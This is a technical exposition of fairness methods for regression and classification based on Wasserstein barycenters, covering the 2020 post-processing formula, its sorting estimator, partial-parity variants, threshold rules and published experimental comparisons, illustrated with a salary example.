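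The measured increase in error can also exceed the increase given by the formula. When Chzhen and colleagues corrected a linear model on the law school data, the mean squared error rose by 0.034, from 0.107 to 0.141, although the KS distance was only 0.15 before the correction. For predictions between 0 and 1, the squared W2 distance cannot exceed the KS distance, so with two groups the formula gives an increase of at most a quarter of the KS distance, or 0.0375. The measured increase is close to this maximum, which two groups could reach only if they were equally large and, wherever people of equal rank had different predictions, one prediction was 0 and the other 1. Much of the increase therefore probably has other causes, such as errors in estimating f and the map.

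Chzhen and colleagues defended their method's lower accuracy by pointing to its larger percentage gain in fairness. On a survey of young Americans, their linear model had about 30% more error than the most accurate competing fair method, but an 82% smaller KS distance. A reviewer replied that this comparison was irrelevant because everyone expects parity to reduce accuracy, and asked whether another method could be equally fair with less error. The theorem rules that out for exact parity and the true regression function.

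### Same rank, same prediction

Chzhen and colleagues interpret the formula as the principle that candidates with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same salary. The formula preserves the order within each group.

Whether this is reasonable depends on why the groups' predictions differ. Zehlike and colleagues contrast two assumptions from earlier work. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in everything relevant, and any difference in scores comes from discrimination or faulty data. The median members of A and B are then equal despite their different scores, and comparing ranks corrects the error. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores are already correct, and comparing ranks introduces an error.

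The order between groups can change drastically. In the salary example, a member of A with a prediction of 21 falls to 16.8, while a member of B with a prediction of 19 rises to 30.4. Anyone who trusts the original predictions will find this hard to accept. Some reversal is unavoidable here unless everyone is paid the same, because everyone in A starts at or above everyone in B and both groups must end up with the same distribution. Zehlike and colleagues describe a more general conflict between parity, keeping the order across groups, and treating similar scores similarly.

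A more specific criticism is that the formula ranks people against their whole group, regardless of ability. Another 2020 reviewer had asked about a connection with counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would not change if the person belonged to another group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) worked out a connection in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They assume that each person has an underlying ability, independent of group, that one can recover from the person's record and group. In their model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability. The best predictor follows the 2020 formula, except that it ranks people only against members of their own group with the same ability.

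They constructed an example in which the original formula goes wrong. Ability is uniform from 0 to 1, and the outcome is roughly ability plus noise in one group and minus ability plus noise in the other. A high prediction therefore tends to indicate high ability in the first group and low ability in the second, so matching ranks across whole groups pairs the most able people in one with the least able in the other. The original 2020 formula achieved demographic parity but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. The new version removed all of it but added more error. In theory, the added squared error is 1/4 for the original formula and 1/3 for the new one, and the measured errors agree closely with these values.

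The example is deliberately extreme, and the difference was smaller on the law school data. With ability estimated from a causal model, the original formula removed 91% of the counterfactual unfairness and the new one 99%, with nearly equal accuracy. With ability estimated by a neural network, the original formula made the counterfactual unfairness about 17 times as large. The new formula removed 80% of the counterfactual unfairness but left 77% of the violation of demographic parity. If this estimate of ability were independent of race, parity at every level of ability would imply parity overall, so the estimate probably still contained information about race. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist in such a case. Their repair also assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group, which is a version of "we're all equal".

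Other critics object to lowering anyone's prediction. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off solely to reduce a disparity. In the salary example, everyone in A loses a fifth of their predicted salary. The company could reach parity without this by raising B's predictions to A's scale.

One reply is that the cuts pay for the raises. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the W2 barycenter leaves the average prediction unchanged, which insurers need because premiums have to cover claims. The median member of A and the median member of B would together cost the company 48 instead of 45, and Chzhen and colleagues give a formula for this extra pay. But A has three members for every two in B, so the cuts and raises cancel across the whole company. Raising B to A's scale instead would increase the wage bill by 25%.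 This reply is persuasive for salaries and premiums, where there is a budget to share, but much weaker for predicted exam grades, since lowering one student's grade does not benefit another.

The formula also does not depend on which group is disadvantaged. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a generally disadvantaged group scores well, moving it to the barycenter takes away part of that advantage, and they advise checking the groups' scores first. In motor insurance, for example, women have the lower predicted risk. For a driver with a 10% predicted chance of a claim, the correction by Charpentier and colleagues raised the figure to 10.4% for a woman and lowered it to 9.8% for a man when the base predictor was a logistic regression. With a random forest, the figures were 12.8% and 8.9%.

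## 2020 to 2025: estimating the map from data

The formula for the best fair predictor uses the true regression function, the distribution of its values in each group, and the groups' exact shares of the population. A company knows none of these, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate them. They use an ordinary trained model in place of the regression function, and sorted lists of its predictions in place of the CDFs and quantile functions.

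### Sorting two halves

The company needs a sample of people from each group, and it splits each sample into two halves. The "rank half" turns a prediction into a rank, and the "quantile half" turns a rank back into a prediction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on everyone in the samples and add a tiny random number to each prediction, drawn uniformly between −σ and σ. (Chzhen and colleagues suggest σ = 0.00001.)
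2. Sort the predictions within each half.
3. For a new person, compute the model's prediction, add another tiny random number, and find the share of values in their own group's rank half that are at or below the result.
4. Read off the value at that rank in every group's quantile half.
5. Average these values, weighting each group by its estimated share of the population.

Suppose the company in the salary example has eight people from each group, with these predictions:

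| | Rank half | Quantile half |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 21, 26, 35, 38 | 22, 28, 33, 39 |
| Group B | 12, 13, 16, 18 | 11, 14, 17, 19 |

A new member of B has a predicted salary of 15. Two of the four values in B's rank half are at or below 15, so the rank is 0.5. The value at rank 0.5 is the second in each quantile half, which is 28 for A and 14 for B. The fair salary is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 14 = 22.4, while the exact formula gives 24. A new member of A with a predicted salary of 30 also has rank 0.5 and gets the same fair salary of 22.4.

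With such small samples, only four fair salaries are possible: 17.6, 22.4, 26.6 and 31. Someone whose prediction is below the whole rank half has rank 0 and gets the lowest of them. (Read literally, the published pseudo-code takes the value one place higher, which leaves nothing to read off for a prediction above the whole rank half. The formula in the text of the paper, used here, avoids this.)

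The random numbers break ties. In the earlier case, the model predicts 15 for everyone in B. Without the random numbers, every stored value would be at or below every new prediction, so everyone in B would have rank 1 and get the top salary. With them, the members of B get random ranks and spread over the same salaries as A. This approximates the random predictor that is optimal when predictions tie, but the same person could get a different salary by asking twice. When predictions don't tie, random numbers this small almost never change a rank.

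Only the base predictor needs labelled data, meaning records that include the true outcome. The five steps use people's records and groups but not their outcomes, so the company could use the CVs of applicants it never hired. It should not reuse the model's training records, because the proofs assume a fresh sample. Models also often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so predictions on the two may be distributed differently. If the company has no unlabelled records, it can keep some labelled ones out of training and use those.

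### Fairness with any base predictor

Chzhen and colleagues prove two fairness guarantees that hold for every base predictor and every distribution of the data. One follows from counting the ranks a new prediction can take. Four stored values leave five gaps, including one below the lowest value and one above the highest. If the stored people and the new person are random draws from the same group, the new prediction is equally likely to land in any gap, so each of the five ranks has probability 1/5 in both A and B. Since both groups get their salaries from the same lists, they also have the same chance of getting each salary.

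If the samples differ in size, the possible ranks differ too, and the match is no longer perfect. For two groups, let min N be the size of the smaller sample, counting both halves. The largest gap between the groups' output CDFs is then at most

2/(min N + 2),

and it is zero when the samples are equally large. With 1,000 people in the smaller sample, the bound is about 0.002.

These probabilities average over all the samples the company might have drawn, but it has only one. B's predictions are uniform from 10 to 20, so with the rank half in the table, 60% of B have predictions below 16 and get at most 22.4. In A, 75% have predictions below 35 and get at most 22.4. The KS distance for this sample is therefore 0.15, which is far below the original 1 but not zero. Another sample might favour the other group, and such errors cancel in the average.

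The other guarantee measures the KS distance separately for each sample and only then takes the average, so the errors cannot cancel. This expected KS distance is at most

6/√(min N + 1).

The bound is 0.19 with 1,000 people and 0.06 with 10,000. With the eight people in the example it is 2, which is uninformative because a KS distance never exceeds 1.

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. If we estimate a CDF from n random values, its expected largest error is at most √(π/(2n)). Each rank half contains N/2 values, so the bound becomes √(π/N). The KS distance after the correction cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' errors, so its expected value is at most about 3.5/√(min N). The constant of 6 is therefore quite loose.

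A company that is responsible for the one system it deploys should care more about the expected KS distance. Neither guarantee concerns accuracy, and both would hold even for a model that guessed at random. Both assume that new people come from the same populations as the samples and that the company knows each person's group.

### Distance from the best fair predictor

Accuracy depends on the base predictor. Chzhen and colleagues bound the average absolute difference between the estimated fair prediction and the best one. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the largest of three terms:

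- b_n^(−1/2), the error of the base predictor after training on n labelled records;
- the sum of p_s/√N_s over the groups, which is the price of not knowing the distributions within groups;
- √(k/N), the price of not knowing the shares of the k groups, which the company estimates from N people.

If the unlabelled sample is a random draw from the whole population, the last two terms shrink at the same rate. Unlabelled records are usually easier to get than labelled ones, so in most applications the base predictor's error dominates.

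The theorem requires assumptions that the fairness guarantees do not. Large errors by the base predictor must be very rare, and in each group the values of the true regression function must have a density between two positive constants. The salary example satisfies the density condition, with densities of 0.05 in A and 0.1 in B.

If the density had no lower limit, half of a group could have predicted salaries between 20 and 22 and the other half between 38 and 40, and a tiny error in rank near the median could then move a salary by 16. If it had no upper limit, many people could have predictions close to one value, and a tiny error in the prediction could then change a person's rank a lot. Chzhen and colleagues call the lower limit "rather strong" and suspect that a weaker condition would be enough, since the method worked well in their tests. They think the upper limit is necessary.

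This result leaves open whether some other fair method could learn faster. Fukuchi answers this question for a wide range of problems using the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a given class of problems. Here the error is the expected squared distance from the best fair predictor, and the methods considered are all those that approach exact parity as the number of samples grows.

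Fair regression cannot be easier than ordinary regression by this measure. If the groups are identical, the regression function is already fair, so a method that finds the best fair predictor also solves the ordinary problem. For the upper bound, Fukuchi shows that post-processing a minimax-optimal base predictor gives an error of at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary minimax error and the error in estimating the maps. Whenever the ordinary error shrinks more slowly than the map error, fair regression has the same best rate as ordinary regression, and post-processing achieves it.

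This should be the usual case, because each map is a function of a single number, while the regression function may have dozens of inputs. In standard theory, the minimax squared error for a function of ten inputs with two derivatives shrinks like n^(−2/7). Fukuchi's bound for equally smooth maps shrinks like n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, these rates are about 0.07 and 0.0006. A developer who wants a more accurate fair model should therefore mostly work on the ordinary model.

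The maps to the barycenter must have slopes between 1/L and L for some constant L (in the salary example the slopes are 0.8 and 1.6). The predictions in each group must satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality, which roughly rules out separate clusters with no predictions between them. The class of possible maps must not be too complex, and the learner must have no advance knowledge of how the groups differ. These assumptions replace the 2020 limits on the density. The base predictor needs only a small expected squared error.

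Fukuchi also argues that the 2020 bound can never shrink faster than n^(−1/2), whereas the new one can. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 2020 bound is for absolute error and the new one is for squared error. A squared error of n^(−4/5) corresponds to a typical error of n^(−2/5), which shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). The more important advances are the weaker assumptions and the proof that no fair method has a better rate.

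The new estimator is also less practical than sorting. It chooses the maps by minimising over a restricted family of functions, and Fukuchi admits that this minimisation may be hard to compute. It guarantees parity only as the samples grow.

### Histograms in place of sorted lists

Sorting can reveal something about the people in the sample, because the corrected outputs are weighted averages of stored predictions. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses histograms instead. The method divides the range of predictions into bins, computes the share of people from each group in each bin, and adds random noise to these shares. Replacing one person in a sample of n changes the shares by at most 2/n in total, so modest noise is enough to hide whether any particular person was in the sample. The method then computes the barycenter and the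 maps from the noisy histograms. Like the 2020 algorithm, it requires no outcomes.

Using more bins leaves fewer people in each, so noise and chance distort the estimated distributions more, while using fewer bins makes the predictions coarser. Xian and colleagues find that using fewer bins always favours fairness over accuracy. With a single bin, everyone gets the same prediction, which is perfectly fair but useless for telling people apart.

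### The 2020 tests

Chzhen and colleagues tested the sorting algorithm on five datasets. CRIME covers 1,994 US communities, split by the Black share of the population. LAW contains the grades of 20,649 law students, and NLSY contains the grades of young Americans from a national survey. Both are split by race. STUD contains the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, and UNIV contains the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university. Both are split by gender.

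The base predictors were linear models, kernel models (which can fit curves) and random forests. Each dataset was split at random 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data. Each cell below gives the average KS distance before and after the correction, followed by the increase in mean squared error.

| Dataset | Linear | Kernel | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 0.55 → 0.12, +24% | 0.52 → 0.09, +42% | 0.45 → 0.08, +65% |
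| LAW | 0.15 → 0.02, +32% | 0.09 → 0.01, +40% | 0.11 → 0.02, +39% |
| NLSY | 0.73 → 0.09, +33% | 0.58 → 0.03, +33% | 0.55 → 0.03, +27% |
| STUD | 0.50 → 0.04, +18% | 0.47 → 0.03, +16% | 0.45 → 0.02, +16% |
| UNIV | 0.14 → 0.02, +33% | 0.10 → 0.02, +20% | 0.10 → 0.01, +14% |

In every case, the correction reduced the KS distance by more than three quarters but noticeably increased the error. For linear models on NLSY, the squared error rose from 0.153 to 0.203.

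The sorting algorithm had the lowest KS distance of all the fair methods in every test, but its advantage varied. The 82% smaller KS distance mentioned earlier, for linear models on NLSY, was relative to a rival that was far from fair, with a KS distance of 0.50 and an error of 0.156. With kernel models on the same data, that rival reached a KS distance of 0.06 with an error of 0.066, while the sorting algorithm reached 0.03 with an error of 0.081. Someone who can tolerate a small disparity might well prefer the rival there for its lower error.

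Some of the corrected KS distances look implausibly small. Each STUD test set has about 195 pupils. With so few people, even a perfectly fair predictor would show a KS distance of about 0.12, because two random samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The reported values are 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably do not measure quite what the paper defines. They are better evidence that the disparity fell than of how far it fell. The CRIME results are more believable, since perfect parity would give a distance of about 0.07 there.

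### Later comparisons

The 2020 algorithm has since become a standard baseline. Zuo, Zhu and Khalili report the worst results for it in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025), which proposes editing a neural network's weights. On law school data, the 2020 algorithm reduced the KS distance only from 0.376 to 0.267, while the squared error rose from 0.055 to 0.061. On the COMPAS reoffending dataset, the KS distance rose from 0.256 to 0.271 and the squared error more than doubled, from 0.185 to 0.403.

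Zuo and colleagues treated the group as unknown at prediction time and trained a second model to guess it, so they did not test the algorithm under its own assumptions. If the guess is wrong, the algorithm ranks a person against the wrong people, and the fairness guarantees no longer apply. Wrong guesses may not fully explain the COMPAS result, since predicting a 50% chance of reoffending for everyone would give an error of only 0.25. The formula they print for the 2020 method omits the term for the person's own group, so their implementation may have been wrong.

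In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues tested the same map with the true groups. With random forests predicting age on the Adult data, the KS distance between men and women fell from 0.168 to 0.024 and the error stayed at 0.015. On law school grades, the distance fell from 0.209 to 0.033 and the error stayed at 0.008. On the crime data, the distance fell from 0.644 to 0.109, but the error rose from 0.020 to 0.037. The crime result is similar to the 2020 result for forests, although the two teams grouped the communities differently.

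In 2020 the correction raised the error on the law school data by 32% to 40%, but in the main 2026 test it raised the error by about 3%. Predicting the same grade for every student satisfies parity exactly, and on the 2026 data it had an error of 0.0101, compared with 0.008 to 0.009 for the base predictors. The best fair predictor can't have a higher error than this constant prediction, so parity itself could have raised the error by at most about a quarter. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that much of the 2020 increase came from estimation error.

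On the crime data, correcting the linear model for exact parity removed about 85% of its advantage over predicting the same crime rate for every community. The constant prediction has an error of 0.055, and the correction raised the linear model's error from 0.022 to 0.050. In theory, knowing the group can never make the best fair predictor worse, but a method that did not use the group at prediction time had an error of only 0.045 and a slightly smaller KS distance. Some of the loss must therefore come from estimation or from the linear model's poor fit.

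## 2020 to 2026: moving predictions only part of the way

Exact parity reduced accuracy considerably on the crime data. The loss was far smaller when Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, predicted the logarithm of income from the records of 207,019 working adults in California, grouped as White and non-White. Their correction removed more than 90% of the distance between the groups' predictions and lowered R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, only from 0.582 to 0.574.

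A company that would lose a lot of accuracy by fully correcting its predictions may prefer to correct them only partly. It then has to decide how to measure the remaining disparity, and different measures lead to different predictors.

### Keeping a fraction of the unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, define the unfairness U(g) of a predictor g as the weighted sum of squared W2 distances from its group distributions to their barycenter. Unfairness is zero exactly when g satisfies demographic parity. For the regression function f, it equals the squared error that exact parity adds (56 in the salary example), so unfairness and accuracy are on the same scale.

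Suppose the company lets a fraction a of the original unfairness remain. The most accurate predictor that meets this condition is

f_a = √a · f + (1 − √a) · g*,

where g* is the best fair predictor. With a = 0.25, everyone moves halfway. The member of B with a predicted salary of 15, who would get 24 under exact parity, gets 19.5, and the member of A at 30 gets 27. A's salaries now run from 18 to 36 and B's from 13 to 26. The unfairness falls from 56 to 14, and the added error is also 14.

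The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. Take any predictor g and let ν be the barycenter of its group distributions. Measure the distance between two families of group distributions by the square root of the weighted sum of squared W2 distances. From f's distributions to g's, this distance is at most the square root of g's added error, because pairing each person's f with their g is one possible coupling. From g's distributions to ν, it is √U(g). The distance from f's distributions to ν is at least √U(f), since no common target is closer than their own barycenter. Therefore

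√(added error of g) + √U(g) ≥ √U(f).

If U(g) is at most a·U(f), the added error must be at least (1 − √a)²U(f). The predictor f_a attains this bound, because it moves every prediction a share 1 − √a of the way to g*. The weighted mean at each rank stays where it was, so the barycenter does not move, and every distance to it shrinks by the factor √a. (Nothing here depends on sorting, so the rule extends to models with several outputs.)

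The resulting trade-off curve is steep near exact parity. Removing half of the unfairness adds about 9% of the error that exact parity would add, removing 99% adds 81%, and removing the last 1% adds the other 19%.

### How much of the bargain is real

Setting a = 0.25 removes three quarters of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full fairness would add. This trade-off looks favorable largely because both quantities are squared. The company has halved the gap between the groups at every rank, so W2 falls from 15.3 to 7.6 and the average gap from 15 to 7.5. Removing the other half would add three times as much squared error as removing the first half did.

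The gap in acceptance rates can shrink even less. If the company gives a benefit to everyone with a predicted salary above 20, the correction reduces the gap from 100 percentage points to 43. At a cutoff of 26, it reduces the gap only from 70 points to 56. Nobody in B passes that cutoff before or after the correction, so all of the reduction comes from A. The KS distance falls from 1 to 0.56.

Chzhen and Schreuder prove that low unfairness limits the KS distance, but their bound depends on the fourth root of U. In the example the bound is about 3.5, which is useless because the KS distance cannot exceed 1. They prefer U partly because it depends on the scale of the predictions. If every salary doubled, the pay gap would double and U would quadruple, but the KS distance would stay the same. This is a good argument when people receive the predicted amount, as with pay, but a weaker one when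 the prediction only determines who passes a cutoff.

If the company instead minimises added error plus λ times unfairness, the solution comes from the same family of predictors. It is f_a with a = 1/(1 + λ)², so λ = 1 gives the halfway correction.

A company can also choose weights other than the groups' population shares. Under exact parity, the median salary in the example is 24 with population shares, 22.5 with equal weights and 21 with weights inversely proportional to group size. Inverse weights pull the majority towards the minority, which lowers pay in this example. With population shares, both partial corrections and exact parity leave the wage bill unchanged.

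In practice, a predictor estimated with a set to the desired level can still exceed that level. Chzhen and Schreuder simulated linear models with five groups and 500 people, and in almost half of the runs the estimated predictor was more unfair than the user allowed. They therefore derived a stricter setting for such models, which kept unfairness within the limit but increased error. They also improved the 2020 sorting algorithm by drawing each person's rank at random within the gap between neighbouring stored values. Parity then holds exactly, on average over samples, even when the groups' sample sizes differ.

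### Limits on the distance between two groups

With a relative target, a quarter of a huge disparity may still be unacceptable. Wang and colleagues instead set an absolute limit ε on the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups. They consider W1, W2 and W∞, where W∞ is the largest gap between two groups at any rank.

With two groups and squared error, the best predictor keeps the weighted average of the groups' predictions at every rank and changes only the gap between them. Changing the average would add error without bringing the groups closer. If the original distance exceeds the limit, the gaps change as follows:

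- **W1, soft-thresholding:** subtract the same amount from the size of every gap, and set gaps smaller than this amount to zero.
- **W2, shrinkage:** multiply every gap by the same factor, ε divided by the original distance.
- **W∞, clipping:** reduce every gap larger than ε to ε, and leave the others alone.

In the salary example, the gap rises steadily from 10 at the bottom rank to 20 at the top. Suppose the company sets each limit so that the average gap falls to 7.5.

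| Rule | Gap at the bottom, median and top | Change in B | Change in A | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-thresholding | 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 | +4.5 for everyone | −3 for everyone | 13.5 |
| Shrinkage | 5, 7.5, 10 | +3 to +6 | −2 to −4 | 14 |
| Clipping | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | +1.5 to +7.5 | −1 to −5 | 15.5 |

Shrinkage gives the same predictor as Chzhen and Schreuder's rule with a = 0.25. The median member of each group gets the same salary under all three rules, but the lowest-paid members of B do best under soft-thresholding and the highest-paid do best under clipping. The choice of distance therefore determines which members of B benefit, although the errors barely differ.

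Soft-thresholding and clipping differ more at other limits. If the company allows an average gap of only 1.25, soft-thresholding subtracts 15 from every gap. The lower halves of the two groups then get identical salaries, while a gap of up to 5 remains at the top. Clipping the gaps at 15 leaves the lower halves unchanged.

Generali Lince and colleagues studied a penalty based on total variation, which is the smallest share of people left without a partner in the other group who has exactly the same prediction. Moving two people closer together does not reduce total variation unless their predictions become equal, so the best predictor merges the pairs that are cheapest to merge and leaves everyone else alone. (They derive this result and its W2 counterpart for group-blind predictors too.)

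In the salary example, the way to halve total variation with the least added error is to merge the upper half of B, at 15 to 20, with the lower half of A, at 20 to 30, so that both range from 18 to 26. This adds an error of 7, half that of the halfway correction, and reduces the KS distance slightly further, to 0.5. Generali Lince and colleagues call this approach "sufficientarian", after the view that what matters is everyone having enough. The label fits poorly here, because the correction does nothing for the lowest-paid half of B.

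In their experiments, the W2 penalty gave better trade-offs even when they measured unfairness by total variation. This is probably because merging predictions reduces total variation only if they match exactly, and estimated predictions rarely do.

### More than two groups

Chzhen and Schreuder's rule shrinks the gaps between all pairs of groups by the same factor, so the pair that starts furthest apart also ends furthest apart. A limit on the distance between each pair mainly affects the pairs that start furthest apart. In a simulation with three groups, Wang and colleagues found that once the limit exceeded about a third of the largest original distance, only one pair was still at the limit. When the limit was half the largest original distance, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

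Checking every pair of groups can matter. In the Californian data, which grouped adults as White, Black or Asian, the largest gap on new data was always between Black and Asian adults, although White adults made up about three quarters of the sample. An audit that compared each group only with White adults would have missed that gap.

The measured losses of accuracy roughly follow the trade-off curve. In two-group simulations, halving the W2 limit produced about a quarter of the full increase in error. On the Californian data with two groups, a limit of 48% of the original distance produced 38% of the accuracy loss seen under exact parity, compared with 27% on the curve. Part of this excess is unrelated to fairness, because converting a prediction into an estimated rank and back slightly lowers accuracy even when the target distribution is the original one. Removing this effect, estimated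 at about 0.0008 of R² from the last step of the results, reduces the 38% to about 31%.

The limits apply to the fitted quantile functions. Predictions for new people can exceed them, because the ranks are only estimates.

### Parity only above a threshold

Some decisions concern only high predictions. For example, a hospital may use predicted risk to choose patients for intensive monitoring, and differences among low-risk patients may not matter. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) therefore requires the groups' CDFs to agree only from a threshold α upwards. In the main version, the user also fixes p, the share of each group with an output of at most α.

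The best predictor again uses a person's rank t within their group:

- If t is at most p, it returns the original prediction or α, whichever is smaller.
- If t is above p, it returns the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank or α, whichever is larger.

When the weighted average at rank p is below α, some people need an output above α but as close to it as possible. No best predictor then exists, so Le Nhat and colleagues use α plus a tiny constant.

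Suppose the salary company sets α = 24 and p = 0.5. The upper half of each group gets the same salaries as under exact parity, from 24 to 32. In the lower half, B keeps its original salaries of 10 to 15. A also keeps its original salaries up to 24, and any above 24 are cut to 24. The added error is 39, compared with 56 under exact parity.

The rule creates a gap in B's predictions. Someone with a predicted salary of 14.9 keeps that prediction, while someone at 15.1 moves to about 24.2. In A, 30% of people end up at exactly 24. If the company gives a benefit to everyone above 24, half of each group gets it, but if it gives the benefit to everyone at 24 or more, 80% of A and 50% of B get it. Simulations by Le Nhat and colleagues showed the same pattern, with a gap below the threshold in one group's predictions and a cluster of predictions around it in the other's.

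The user can also let the method choose the p that adds the least error. In the salary example, this is about 0.75, with an added error of 34. A quarter of each group then earns more than 24, compared with 80% of A and nobody in B under the original model. The share of the whole company above 24 falls from 48% to about 25%, so minimising error achieves parity largely by taking high salaries away from A. A company that cares about how many people exceed the threshold should fix p itself.

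For the part above the threshold, Le Nhat and colleagues prove a guarantee like the 2020 one for the expected KS distance. They used random forests to test the version that chooses p, on data about law school grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. For the house prices, the groups were the north and south of the state. As they lowered the threshold, the error and the overall KS distance moved from those of the uncorrected model towards those of exact parity.

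### What happens near a cutoff

If only one cutoff matters, even parity in the tail is more than the company needs. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, by Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), requires the groups' CDFs to match only at chosen points. They note that pay-transparency rules in the EU and the UK already focus on medians and quartiles. In the salary example, the company could require only that half of each group be above 24. The table compares this rule with the others for two people near the cutoff.

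| Rule | Share above 24, A and B | B member predicted 18 | A member predicted 28 | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80%, 0% | 18 | 28 | 0 |
| Soft-thresholding | 65%, 5% | 22.5 | 25 | 13.5 |
| Shrinkage | 67%, 15% | 23.4 | 25.2 | 14 |
| Clipping | 69%, 22% | 24.3 | 25.4 | 15.5 |
| Parity at 24 only | 50%, 50% | just above 24 | 24 | 11 |
| Parity above 24 | 50%, 50% | 28.8 | 24 | 39 |
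| Exact parity | 50%, 50% | 28.8 | 22.4 | 56 |

Parity at 24 alone equalises the acceptance rates, which the distance limits do not, and adds less error than any of them. But it puts the upper half of B just above 24 and leaves the upper half of A at 30 to 40. If the company later raises the cutoff to 25, half of A passes and nobody in B does. Parity above 24 protects B against this change but adds more than three times as much error.

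A limit on W1, W2 or W∞ guarantees very little at any particular cutoff. If everyone in A had a predicted salary of 25 and everyone in B had 23, the groups would be only 2 apart by all three distances, but a cutoff of 24 would accept all of A and none of B. For each person, though, a W∞ limit caps how much more someone of the same rank in the other group can receive.

Small errors in rank matter much more under the rules that equalise rates at a cutoff. If the company estimates ranks in B from 500 people, the standard error at the median is about 2 percentage points, or 0.2 in predicted salary. Members of B with predictions between about 14.8 and 15.2 could easily land on either side of the jump. Charpentier and colleagues warn that such jumps can create unexpected incentives, and that a poor choice of thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere. They advise users to publish their thresholds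 and test how the results change under different ones.

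## 2022 to 2023: exact results for classification

A bank with a fixed cutoff wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. The 2019 method doesn't guarantee this, because it treats all changed decisions as equally bad. For two classes, such as "will repay" and "won't repay", the most accurate fair classifier applies the 2020 regression formula and then a cutoff.

Let η be the true probability that a person will repay, given their record and group. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with η of at least 1/2. *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) proves that the most accurate group-aware classifier with parity of decisions uses the same threshold and only replaces η with a fair score, obtained by applying the 2020 formula to η.

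### Why the cutoff stays at 1/2

Accepting someone is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. If a group has a fixed number of places, giving those places to the people with the highest η therefore minimises the errors. Parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group, so the bank must accept everyone above the same rank γ within each group.

Only γ remains to be chosen. Accepting the people at rank t in every group, instead of rejecting them, changes the error rate in proportion to

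p₁(1 − 2Q₁(t)) + … + p_k(1 − 2Q_k(t)).

This is negative exactly when the weighted average of the groups' probabilities at rank t is above 1/2. That average is the fair score, and it rises with t, so the bank should accept everyone at or above the rank where it reaches 1/2. This argument doesn't use squared error, but it leads to the same score as regression because both problems depend on the same average at each rank.

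The W1 barycenter instead uses a weighted median, which accepts a rank if the groups with probabilities above the cutoff make up most of the population, however narrowly they pass. The average also accounts for how far each group is from the cutoff. In the earlier example, where 60% of people had a probability of 0.51 and the rest had 0.05, the median led the bank to accept everyone. The average is 0.326, so the bank rejects everyone, which is far more accurate.

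The argument works for other cutoffs too. If a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as a missed good one, the bank should accept people with a fair score of at least 0.8. The same fair score therefore works for every cutoff. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that requiring demographic parity for scores, which is stricter than requiring it for decisions, does not reduce accuracy any further here.

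They assume that η has a continuous distribution on an interval within each group. Otherwise, as in regression, ties may require random decisions.

### Two groups, two thresholds

Suppose two groups are equally large, with η uniform from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The fair score is then uniform from 0.1 to 0.9 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted if η is at least 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
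| Fair score for someone at rank t | 0.1 + 0.8t | 0.1 + 0.8t |
| Value of η at which the fair score is 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accepted under parity | 50% | 50% |

The bank now rejects someone in A with a 55% chance of repaying and accepts someone in B with a 45% chance. The decision changes for 12.5% of each group. On average, these changes raise the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points, so the error rate rises by 1.25 points, from 28.75% to 30%.

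Gaucher and colleagues give a general formula for this price:

E|η − 1/2| − E|f* − 1/2|,

where f* is the fair score. Here it is 0.2125 − 0.2 = 0.0125. Parity costs accuracy only at ranks where some groups are above 1/2 and others below. If everyone in one group had a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and everyone in another between 0.8 and 0.9, accepting everyone would be the most accurate rule and would also satisfy parity. In regression, by contrast, any difference between the groups' distributions has a price.

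They also show that the accuracy lost by requiring fairness is at most the square root of Chzhen and Schreuder's unfairness measure U. In the two-threshold example, this bound is 10 percentage points, eight times the actual loss. It is still simpler and more general than the bound that motivated the first barycenter repairs, since that bound covered only two groups.

Partial parity increases the error rate even less. If the bank keeps half of the original gap in acceptance rates, the best thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45, and the error rate rises by about 0.3 points.

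### The F-score and other measures

Accuracy can be a poor measure when positive cases are rare, because a classifier that rejects everyone will usually be right. Many developers use the F-score instead, which gives no credit for correct rejections. It equals

2 × P(accepted and positive) / (P(positive) + P(accepted)).

This is harder to optimise, since the value of accepting one person depends on how many others the classifier accepts. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the best classifier under parity still applies a threshold to the same fair score. For the F-score, the threshold θ solves

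P(positive) × θ = E[max(f* − θ, 0)].

The left side rises with θ and the right side falls, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example, θ is about 0.36, which gives acceptance thresholds of 0.46 for group A and 0.26 for group B. The classifier then accepts about 67% of each group, and the F-score rises from 0.70 to 0.72.

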